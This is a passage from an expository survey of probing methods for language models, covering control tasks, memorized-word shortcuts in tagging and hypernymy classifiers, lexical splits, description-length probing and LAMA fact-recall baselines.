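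Nastase and Merlo then tested whether the vectors encode the sequence of phrases in a sentence. Their sentences have a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, with singular or plural nouns, which makes 14 patterns: 2 without a prepositional phrase, 4 with one and 8 with two. A system had to match each sentence to another with the same pattern, and it did this very well with vectors from BERT and Electra. But every added phrase makes the sentence longer, so length alone would largely separate the three groups. Length would not indicate which nouns are plural, so a system that can also separate the patterns within each group is using more than length.

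## Memorized words in part-of-speech and span-labelling probes

Many probes examine single words instead of whole sentences. The most common task is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the activation for one word and predicts the word's tag, such as noun or verb. The probe can usually identify the word from its activation, and most words nearly always have the same tag. The probe can therefore do well by recalling the tag the word had in training.

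Suppose a corpus has 100 tokens and only four different words:

| Word | Determiner | Noun | Verb | Correct with the word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| dog | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| walks | 0 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| love | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | 50 | 27 | 23 | **93** |

A lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag scores 93%, while always answering "determiner" scores 50%. Context therefore matters for only 7% of tokens, and a probe that scores 97% beats the table by four percentage points.

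The result is similar on real text. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), such a table reached 89.9% on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news articles in which each word is hand-labelled with one of 45 tags.

### Fewer training sentences

Zhang and Bowman compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Besides parts of speech, they tested 1,327 finer labels called supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours (for example, one label might mark a verb that needs an object to its right). They trained the probe on about 40,000 sentences, then on 10% and 1% of that amount. The table shows the percentage accuracy for each network's better layer. The trained network in it is a language model that reads in both directions.

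| Task and share of probe training data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, training the network adds only 3.1 points on parts of speech. With 1% of the data it adds 20.3.

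Zhang and Bowman propose that the untrained network's activations preserve the word and its neighbours, and that a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations go with which tags. Pretraining gives similar words similar vectors. Without it, the probe has to learn each word separately, and 400 sentences contain too few words for that.

To check the explanation, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single activation. Every trained network did worse at this than the untrained ones, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from better recall of the exact words nearby. But an untrained network scored 93.8%, so a score in the mid-nineties is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

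### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring directly how much a probe can memorize. Their control task works as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, using each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every "dog", in training and test sentences alike, has that tag.
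3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Test it on the held-out sentences and subtract its accuracy from that of the original probe.

The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Grammatical knowledge does not help a probe predict the random tags. The probe must identify each word and memorize its tag, so it can only guess the tags of words that were not in the training data.

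Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "dogs chase cats", "dogs" depends on "chase". The control randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model. Since dependencies involve pairs of words, the simplest probe for them is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each word's activation.

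| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech probes, adding a hidden layer raised the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help on this task. Deciding whether to use a hidden layer is harder for dependency edges, where hidden layers improve the real score by several points.

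Selectivity can also differ between two sets of activations on which a probe scores about the same. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Words were harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so the probe probably relied less on them there.

A control task measures what a probe could memorize, not what it did memorize on the real task. High selectivity doesn't rule out a lookup either. If activations contained only each word's most frequent tag, a probe on them would score 93% in the four-word corpus. With a larger vocabulary, it would do badly on the random tags because it couldn't tell one noun from another. It would therefore be highly selective without any information about context.

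Hewitt and Liang's premise that only the probe can learn the control task is also questionable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on random tags for a prompt-based probe, although other tests had suggested that this probe was the least prone to learning the task by itself. The paper therefore concludes that random labels may not isolate the probe's contribution, since the activations do contribute the identity of the word.

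Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages for inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for a word's base form. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for base forms, although accuracy on base forms was high in the early layers. They attribute that accuracy mostly to surface correlations. However, a word such as "walked" nearly always has the same base form, so the real task is itself close to a lookup, and selectivity would be low even if the activations identified every word perfectly.

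Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to extend to whole sentences, but they do extend to some other cues, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so position is a cue, and one control assigns a random label to each position. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position is as informative as before but nothing else predicts the label. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. The same method would suit part-of-speech tagging. If the real tags were shuffled among all occurrences of "love", a control probe could learn only the word's usual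 tag, and any advantage the real probe had over it would have to come from context.

### Recovering the neighbours

A probe that uses context may be using only the adjacent words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the neighbour test on BERT and ELMo. From one BERT activation, a probe with 64 hidden units identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%, choosing from a vocabulary of 8,282. For words two and three steps away, accuracy fell to 24.2% and 14.7%. The probe reached at most about 12% on BERT's input layer, which has not yet mixed in any context.

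These figures probably understate the available information, since a probe that predicts "walks" instead of "walked" is marked wrong but has still recovered something useful. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose a context-only hypothesis, in which the probe itself works out the grammar using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found syntax in activations should be able to reject this hypothesis.

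The usual baselines can't rule out that a probe relies on memorized neighbouring words. Control tasks test memory for single words, and context-free word vectors contain no information about the neighbours. Vectors from an untrained network do contain it, but a trained network may store it in a form the probe can use more easily. Memorized neighbours could also explain the well-known pattern that part of speech is easiest to read from low layers and sentence structure from middle ones. In BERT, adjacent words are easiest to recover in layers 2 and 3, and more distant words in layers 5 and 6.

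Restricting the training data clearly separated trained from untrained networks, but it gave a different result when the baseline was BERT's input layer. With up to 1,024 examples, probes for dependency labels (such as subject or object) did better on that layer than on layer 6. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that frequent words such as "the" are easier to recognize in the input layer, which lets the probe learn the simplest relations first.

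The hypothesis matters more for some properties than for others. A human reader would use the words "the" and "is" around "love" to decide that it is a noun, so a tagging probe that relies on them is hardly taking a shortcut. The objection is more serious for dependency edges, because the usual claim is that the activations contain the parse, whereas a list of nearby words would only give the probe the information to work one out.

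### Repeated spans in edge probing

Edge probing extends these tests to spans of one or more words. The probe receives the activations for one or two marked spans and predicts a label. For example, it might classify "Barack Obama" as a person or predict whether "he" refers to Obama. Any information it has about the rest of the sentence comes from those activations.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 such datasets covering ten tasks. Many test spans also occurred in the training data. Their main rule, Mem-Exact, marks a test item as biased if its span occurs in training with only one label, as when "Google" is always an organization. A second rule covers spans that occur with several labels, where the right one can still be guessed from how often each occurred. A third rule, the baseline, guesses uniformly among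 the labels.

They then removed the marked items from the test sets, but not the training data, and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies that had random weights. The table shows results for BERT under the Mem-Exact rule, using a probe with one hidden layer. Figures are percentages, and the accuracies before removal are calculated from the relative drops the study reports.

| Dataset | Items removed | BERT, before → after | Random BERT, before → after |
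|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 → 84.3 | 82.9 → 48.8 |
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1 | 97.3 → 83.0 | 79.9 → 28.0 |
| Names (CoNLL 2003) | 86.9 | 96.9 → 86.6 | 85.0 → 57.3 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 93.1 → 86.9 | 65.2 → 44.1 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32.1 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 |
| Dependency edges (English Web Treebank) | 42.4 | 83.7 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 72.7 |
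| Relations between nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 → 65.0 | 26.1 → 26.0 |

On the Penn Treebank tags, the gap between BERT and its random copy grew from 14 to 35 points. The random encoders lost more than the pretrained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets, usually more than twice as much. Four of the other six datasets had few items to remove. The rule removed a large share of the items in the remaining two, both dependency-edge datasets, but the gap did not grow.

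Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random encoders depend heavily on memorized spans, while probes on pretrained encoders do so much less. The sharp drops support this, but their meaning depends on which words remained in the test sets. If 97% of the Penn Treebank's test words had a single tag in training, a lookup table should score about 97%, far above the 89.9% that Zhang and Bowman measured on the same corpus. The rule therefore probably removed nearly every test word that also appeared in training, whether or not its tag varied. That leaves roughly 1,600 words that are new to the probe, much like a split with no shared words. If so, the result is good evidence that BERT's activations let a probe tag unfamiliar words, but much weaker evidence about familiar, ambiguous words such as "love", for which context decides the tag.

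### Is a stronger probe a better one?

Hewitt and Liang preferred probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct tag, is at least as large, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason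 to weaken the probe, and no difference between extracting a property and learning the task.

They also object to the random tags because a control task makes every word unambiguous, unlike real language, and its best solution is a lookup table. Penalizing probes for memorizing seems arbitrary to them, since knowing a language includes knowing its words.

This is a good answer to the objection that strong probes are inherently invalid, but it doesn't show how much of the information comes from context, because a word's identity is also informative about its tag. To measure the contribution of context, Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the initial uncertainty about the tag is 3.61 bits. The best probe leaves 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context contributes 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial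 uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages tested. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

As Pimentel and colleagues point out, the argument implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English instead of one about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about tags as the sentence does. Researchers want to know how easily they can extract that information, but Pimentel and colleagues don't define ease of extraction.

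Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, respond by counting only what a chosen kind of probe, such as a linear one, can use. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original, they note, but is much less useful. Their method also deals directly with word identity. One probe receives the word's context-free vector B together with the activation, and another receives B and a row of zeros:

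gain = score(B, activation) − score(B, zeros)

Both probes receive the word, so the gain measures what the activation adds. An ordinary comparison with the baseline B can miss this contribution. If an activation encoded tags only where the word alone doesn't determine them, it would score worse than B and appear uninformative. In RoBERTa, ordinary comparisons suggest that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The fading disappears when the probes are also given the word, so the later layers lose information that the word already provides. The method does not address Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection, though, because the gain may still come from neighbouring words.

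### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure how easily a probe learns. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, Alice needs one bit to send that label, and if the probability is 0.9, she needs 0.15 bits.

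In online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. She and the receiver then train the same probe on these labels, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the data run out. The description length is the total number of bits sent. If the probe can learn a rule from a few examples, most of the later labels take few bits, whereas labels it must memorize for thousands of unrelated words keep taking many bits for much longer. A second version, variational coding, adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights to those needed to send the labels.

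On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The description lengths under variational coding differed much more, at 85,000 bits for the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. On ELMo's context-free input layer, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code (163,000 bits against 267,000). Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. This largely resolves the concern that selectivity depends on the choice of probe.

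Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that more complex probing methods are needed, because ordinary probes separated pretrained from random encoders once the repeated spans were removed. They contrast this with Voita and Titov's data, where accuracies were often close. But the two studies used different baselines. Voita and Titov's random ELMo kept its trained word vectors and scored 95.7% on parts of speech, against 97.8% for the full model, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomized everything. Much of the larger gap they found existed before they removed any items.

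Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that for simple probes and large datasets the model's description length is about (p/2)·log n, where p is the number of weights and n the number of examples. That length would be the same for both encoders. Yet Voita and Titov's probe for the random-tag comparison started with about two million weights and had 950,000 training tokens, so a formula for large n may not apply to it. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of description-length probes.

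Description length still doesn't solve the artifact problem, because any rule that makes the dataset's labels easy to predict, even a wrong one, shortens the code. Memorizing a random tag for every word takes many bits, but a probe can learn a single give-away word, such as "yesterday" in the earlier tense data, from a handful of sentences. Its code may well be shorter than that of a probe that has to detect tense.

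## Memorized words in tests of word relations

Some probes take two words and classify how they are related. The most studied relation is hypernymy, in which the second word names a category that includes the first. For example, "animal" is a hypernym of "cat". A classifier for this task usually takes one vector per word and outputs yes or no. It can do well by memorizing which words tend to be categories, without comparing the two words.

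In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined two popular designs for classifying word relations. One places the two words' vectors end to end (concatenation), and the other subtracts one vector from the other. Two of their five datasets contained only hypernymy, and three covered other kinds of inference from one word to another. They concluded that both designs learn how typical the second word is as a category, which they called lexical memorization. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, explain that such a classifier accepts cat–animal because "animal" is usually a right answer, so it will also accept sofa–animal. Word vectors at the time were the same in every sentence, but the classifiers worked just like probes.

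### Accepting rifles as animals

This behaviour raises scores on common datasets. BLESS pairs 200 concrete nouns with their categories, parts, properties and typical events, and with random words. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) used nine tenths of BLESS for most of its experiments. The 1,185 hypernym pairs in that portion have only 129 different categories as their second words. Each category therefore occurs in about nine pairs on average, so a random split will put most categories in both the training and the test set.

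Mismatched pairs, which join a word to a category that belongs to another word, can test whether a classifier uses the relation between the two words. *Hypernyms under Siege* added 139 of these pairs to the BLESS test data, including rifle–animal and salmon–weapon. The best classifier classified 121 of them as correct. Its average precision over its 100 most confident answers, which is 1 if all of them are right, fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The same score rose from 0.818 to 0.882 for a measure that compares the contexts in which the two words occur and does not learn from labelled pairs.

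Models that predict graded judgements show the same fault. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how far one thing is a type of another, for 2,616 pairs. They then trained linear regressions on concatenated word vectors to predict the ratings. People gave mammal–animal 10, rib–animal 0.35 and plant–animal 0.13, but an ordinary regression predicted 7.14, 6.94 and 6.95, apparently because the second word in each pair was "animal".

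### Why a linear classifier cannot match pairs

With concatenated vectors this failure is unavoidable. A linear classifier has one set of weights, u, for the first word's vector x, and another, v, for the second word's vector y:

score(x, y) = u·x + v·y + b = f(x) + g(y) + b

Each word contributes a fixed amount, whatever its partner. Now take two correct pairs, cat–animal and apple–fruit, and exchange their categories. The four words and the two constants are the same as before, so

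score(cat, animal) + score(apple, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(apple, animal)

A classifier that labels all four pairs correctly would need two positive scores on the left and two negative scores on the right. A positive sum cannot equal a negative one, so no such classifier exists, however good the vectors are and however many examples it is trained on. A classifier can get three of the four pairs right, for example with scores of 3 and 1 on the left and −1 and 5 on the right, but it then gives the incorrect pair apple–animal a higher score than either correct pair.

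Its ranking is no better than guessing. If g(animal) is larger than g(fruit), cat–animal correctly beats cat–fruit, but apple–animal incorrectly beats apple–fruit. Comparing pairs that share a second word also gives one right and one wrong result. Two of the four comparisons between a correct and an incorrect pair are therefore right, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Multiplying the vectors element by element lets a linear classifier score how the two words relate, but subtracting them does not, because w·(y − x) = w·y − w·x, which still has a separate term for each word. For example, suppose "cat" and "animal" both have the vector (1, 0), while "apple" and "fruit" have (0, 1). The score x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ − ½ is then ½ for the two correct pairs and −½ for the mismatched ones. Squared differences also work, since (yᵢ − xᵢ)² contains the product xᵢyᵢ. Products and squared differences stay the same when the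 two words swap places, so a classifier that should accept cat–animal and reject animal–cat also needs the concatenated vectors. A nonlinear classifier, such as one with a hidden layer, can learn interactions between the words by itself, but it won't necessarily do so.

Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, compared these options using classifiers that had to name the relation in each pair. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's answers for a relation that are right) with recall (the share of the relation's pairs that it finds). "Both words" is the best simple combination, such as a concatenation or sum, and "products" adds products or squared differences. The lexical splits apply to both words of a pair. The ROOT09 dataset includes mismatched pairs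 among its negative examples.

| Dataset and split | Linear: second word only | Linear: both words | Linear: with products | Nonlinear: second word only | Nonlinear: both words | Nonlinear: with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, random | 84.4 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| BLESS, lexical | 69.9 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 69.8 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| ROOT09, random | 68.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 66.1 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
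| ROOT09, lexical | 66.7 | 66.0 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 76.8 | 81.6 |

On BLESS with a random split, a linear classifier given only the second word does slightly better than one given both words. Memorized words are only part of the reason. The second word's part of speech also indicates the relation, since properties in BLESS are adjectives and events are verbs. Vu and Shwartz found that a classifier on concatenated vectors labelled the unrelated pair cloak–good as a property and cloak–hurl as an event.

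ROOT09 is the better test, and its results match the proof's prediction. Giving a linear classifier the first word doesn't help, even though its training data included mismatched pairs. Adding products raises its score by 18.7 points, but they help a nonlinear classifier much less.

A classifier with product features may still not have learned hypernymy. Vu and Shwartz attribute the gain from these features mostly to similarity. In BLESS, the average cosine similarity is 0.141 for random pairs (noun, verb and adjective pairs combined), 0.279 for hypernyms, and 0.426 for two members of the same category, such as two animals. A classifier could accept a pair whenever the second word is a typical category and the two words are similar. That rule rejects rifle–animal but would probably accept plant–animal.

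### Traces of "such as"

If classifiers only memorized words, they should fail on new ones. To find out what the classifiers had learned, Roller and Erk took the half of the weight vector that applies to the category and listed the words whose vectors were closest to it in direction. Few of these words were in the training data. For BLESS, the listed words included "goods", "lifeform" and "equipment".

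Roller and Erk then compared the classifier's weights with vectors for grammatical contexts instead of words. Nearly all the closest contexts were phrases that introduce examples, as in "animals such as cats" or "animals including cats". Linguists call these Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who used them in 1992 to collect hypernyms from text. Roller and Erk's word vectors were compressed counts of the contexts each word occurs in, so the vector for "animal" partly reflects how often "such as" follows it. The classifier learned to use this information from labelled word pairs alone.

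This explains how a classifier can recognize an unfamiliar category, but it doesn't support the claim that the classifier relates the two words. A true Hearst pattern has both words in one sentence, whereas the trace only indicates that "animal" is often followed by examples of some kind, which is equally true whether "animal" is paired with "cat" or "rifle".

Roller and Erk therefore built a model that combines the traces with the similarity of the two words, and measured how much each contributed. On BLESS, removing the traces lowered F1 by 0.136. In LEDS, the negative pairs are reshuffled positive ones, so the same words occur under both labels and evidence about single words is of little use. Removing the traces there raised F1 by 0.008, while removing similarity lowered it by 0.099.

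The strength of the traces depends on the vectors. Levy and colleagues had found only weak signs of "such" and "of", and an earlier study with vectors that ignored grammar had found none. Roller and Erk's vectors stored "such as" and the noun that follows it as a single context, which made the pattern much easier to detect.

### Building a lexical split and paying for it

A lexical split divides the vocabulary into training, validation and test words. It loses little data when only one word in each example matters. It loses more with word pairs, because the researcher has to discard every pair whose two words fall into different parts.

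One can estimate the loss in advance. If shares a, b and c of the words go to the three parts, and the two words of a pair fall independently, the share of pairs that survives is

a² + b² + c²

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, aimed to use roughly 70% of the surviving pairs for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation. That requires dividing the words among the three sets at about 54%, 32% and 14%. The formula then gives a survival rate of 41%, and they kept 28,295 of 70,679 pairs, or 40%.

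Separating training words from test words discards fewer pairs if few pairs have a word in each group. *RankAlign* (2025), which fine-tunes language models on hypernymy instead of probing them, treats words as points in a network and pairs as links, and uses an algorithm to look for two groups with few links between them. Its dataset has only 44 categories, which makes such groups easier to find. The groups probably also differ in topic, in which case a low test score could reflect unfamiliar topics as well as unfamiliar words.

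| Dataset | Random split: training / validation / test | Lexical split: training / validation / test | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and colleagues | 49,475 / 3,534 / 17,670 | 20,335 / 1,350 / 6,610 | 40% |
| HyperLex | 1,831 / 130 / 655 | 1,133 / 85 / 269 | 57% |
| RankAlign | 3,000 / none / 1,000 | 2,676 / none / 419 | 77% |

The validation words also need to be kept separate from the training words. Researchers use validation data to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights. Shwartz and colleagues note that if those data contain training words, researchers will tend to choose settings that help the classifier memorize. Levy and colleagues had taken their validation pairs from the training set.

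Roller and Erk preferred a rotating scheme, in which they divided the first words of all pairs into 20 groups and tested on one group at a time, removing from the training data every pair that shared any word with the test pairs. Every pair is tested exactly once and none is permanently discarded, but the size of the training set varies greatly between rounds. They also found that redrawing a split with a different random seed could change the results considerably, so a single lexical split is weak evidence about small differences.

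### How much of the drop is memorization?

Scores usually fall when researchers move from a random to a lexical split, but the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of memorization. In the study by Shwartz and colleagues, the best classifier on word vectors fell from an F1 of 0.746 to 0.637. SLQS, which compares how informative two words' contexts are to determine which word is more general, fell slightly more, from 0.589 to 0.464. Yet SLQS cannot memorize categories, because it has only a threshold and a few settings to tune. The lexical test set must have been harder in some other way, or the smaller validation set made tuning less reliable.

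HyperLex has a similar problem. Verbs make up 17.3% of the pairs in its random test set and 26.4% in its lexical one. The correlation with human ratings falls from 0.299 on the random set to 0.199 on the lexical set for a baseline that uses only word frequency, but rises from 0.212 to 0.261 for one that measures distance in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Neither baseline learns from the training pairs, so these differences come from the test pairs. A cleaner measurement would use the same test pairs for two classifiers trained on equally many pairs, with the test words appearing in only one of the training sets.

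*Hypernyms under Siege* reports that supervised scores "did not decrease dramatically" under a lexical split, contrary to what Levy and colleagues had found, and suggests that the difference comes from the size of the training sets. Levy and colleagues discarded about half of their pairs and divided the rest equally, which left about a quarter of the data for training. *Hypernyms under Siege* discarded about 30% and trained on nine tenths of the remainder, or about 63% of the data.

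A classifier can score well on new words while still ignoring how the two words in a pair are related. For example, "device" is in the BLESS training data and "appliance" is in the test data, and the two have similar vectors. *Hypernyms under Siege* therefore proposes that classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain typical categories. As with the tense probes, a lexical split prevents a classifier from recalling a word it saw in training, but not from recognizing a similar one. Testing on mismatched pairs detects both shortcuts without discarding any data.

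The HyperLex regressions did much worse than those classifiers. Under the lexical split, almost none of the ordinary regressions beat the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which involves no training. The regressions had 1,133 training pairs and vectors of 300 numbers per word, so a shortage of data may explain this result as much as reliance on familiar words does.

### Which split to report

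Shwartz and colleagues object to treating the lexical split as the proper test. Someone who uses a hypernymy detector to extend a dictionary will mostly meet new pairs in which at least one word appeared in the training data. It then helps to know that "animal" is often a category, but a lexical split keeps the classifier from using this knowledge. They doubt that pairs of two unseen words are common enough to justify such restrictive training.

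They also found that the lexical split lowered the scores of their own system, HypeNET, which uses sentences that contain both words. With the random split, it learned specific patterns such as "X is a Y published", which is good evidence when Y is "magazine". With the lexical split, it learned only the general pattern "X is Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". Its F1 without word vectors fell from 0.761 to 0.660, which Shwartz and colleagues attribute to overgeneralizing, not to memorization. With word vectors, its F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.700.

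This argument is sound for tools but carries less weight for probes. A researcher who probes a network wants to know what its activations contain, and a memorized list of categories is stored in the probe rather than in the activations. The lexical split is therefore better for probing. Vulić and colleagues publish both splits for HyperLex, so readers can choose the one that suits the claim they want to check.

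Vu and Shwartz favour a third option, holding out a whole topic, such as all the pairs about vehicles. On BLESS this was no stricter than a lexical split, although they expect it to be, because whole regions of the vector space are then new. The linear classifier scored 69.9 on new topics and 70.6 under the lexical split, while the nonlinear one improved from 63.0 under the lexical split to 78.7 on new topics. A classifier given only the second word still scored 70.9, presumably because adjectives and verbs reveal the relation in every topic. On K&H+N, which has only three topics, the score for the best linear combination of both words fell from 74.0 to 38.6, but Vu and Shwartz attribute the drop to the uneven distribution of relations across topics.

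### Relation probes in language models

Relation probes on language models can memorize words, as tagging probes can. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 test of hypernymy in BERT that used 576 word pairs and a probe with one hidden layer. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the category word was new to the probe, but below 0.60, close to guessing, when both words were new. The high accuracy therefore depended on the probe having already seen the specific word, such as "cat", and holding out only the categories would have missed the problem.

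Some later work does not keep training and test words separate. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) gives a probe two words and has it identify the hypernym. The paper explicitly aims to keep the probe from memorizing which words tend to be hypernyms, but its test set of 25,000 examples holds out only pairs, so the individual words can also appear in training. An additive score can also solve the task. If g measures how general a word is, a positive g(animal) − g(cat) is enough to identify "animal" as the category in cat–animal. A good result would therefore show that the vectors encode generality, but not necessarily that they encode which things are kinds of which others.

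Cao and colleagues do keep the training and test words apart, and they count different forms of a word, such as "cat" and "cats", as the same. Their probe scores a pair with a bilinear function, xᵀWy, where the matrix W has a weight for every combination of a number in x with a number in y. This can express pairings that an additive score cannot. But it does not exclude the old shortcut. If the activations of all words have a component m in common, so that x·m is about the same number c for every x, then the matrix W = mpᵀ gives

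xᵀWy = (x·m)(p·y) ≈ c(p·y)

which depends on the second word only. The separation of words is therefore still necessary. With it in place, Cao and colleagues find that one-way relations such as hypernymy are fairly distinct in the activations, and more so than two-way relations such as synonymy and antonymy.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) also keep training and test words separate, but they find antonymy the easiest relation to identify. They put each word pair in a short prompt such as "Consider A and B together", average the activations over all tokens, and train a linear probe to distinguish synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms (the reverse of hypernyms, as in dog–beagle) and random pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was 0.98 for antonyms, 0.84 for hyponyms, 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.74 for synonyms. Guessing among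 the five classes would give 0.20.

The impossibility proof does not apply to this probe, although it is linear. The model has already processed A when it computes the activation for B, so that activation may already contain the result of comparing the two words. That makes the scores more interesting than those of a linear classifier on separate word vectors. However, some cues remain even when the training and test sets share no words. Many English antonyms differ only by a prefix, as "happy" and "unhappy" do, and a probe could learn this pattern from one set of words and apply it to another. For hypernyms, a general word in second position is also a cue, and prompts that pair "rifle" with "animal" would show how much the probe depends on it.

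## Templates and name cues in tests of factual recall

Researchers also test which facts language models have learned about the world, such as a poet's birthplace or a phone's maker. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, the best-known test of this kind. Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A hand-written template for each relation, such as "X was born in [blank]", turns the facts into sentences with a gap. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for each gap, and its score is the share of facts for which it ranks the right answer first. The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations.

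LAMA measures recall by prompting the model, not by training a probe on its activations, so it has no classifier that could memorize words as the hypernymy classifiers did. A model can still answer correctly without knowing the fact, because the subject's name may suggest the answer or because the template tends to produce a frequent answer. The same cues can affect probes that read facts from activations.

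A poorly worded template can also make a model miss a fact it knows, so Petroni and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on what the model knows. The table shows their results for two sizes of BERT, in percent. The constant guess always gives a relation's most frequent answer in the test data, so no other constant guess could score higher.

| Type of relation | Constant guess | BERT-base | BERT-large |
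|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capitals (2 relations) | 1.8 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one, such as birthplaces (23) | 23.9 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many, such as shared borders (16) | 22.0 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| All 41 relations | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT clearly beats the constant guess on capitals, but by less than three points on many-to-many relations. Petroni and colleagues caution that BERT may not get its answers for the right reasons, since it could have learned which words tend to occur together.

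### What a constant guess scores

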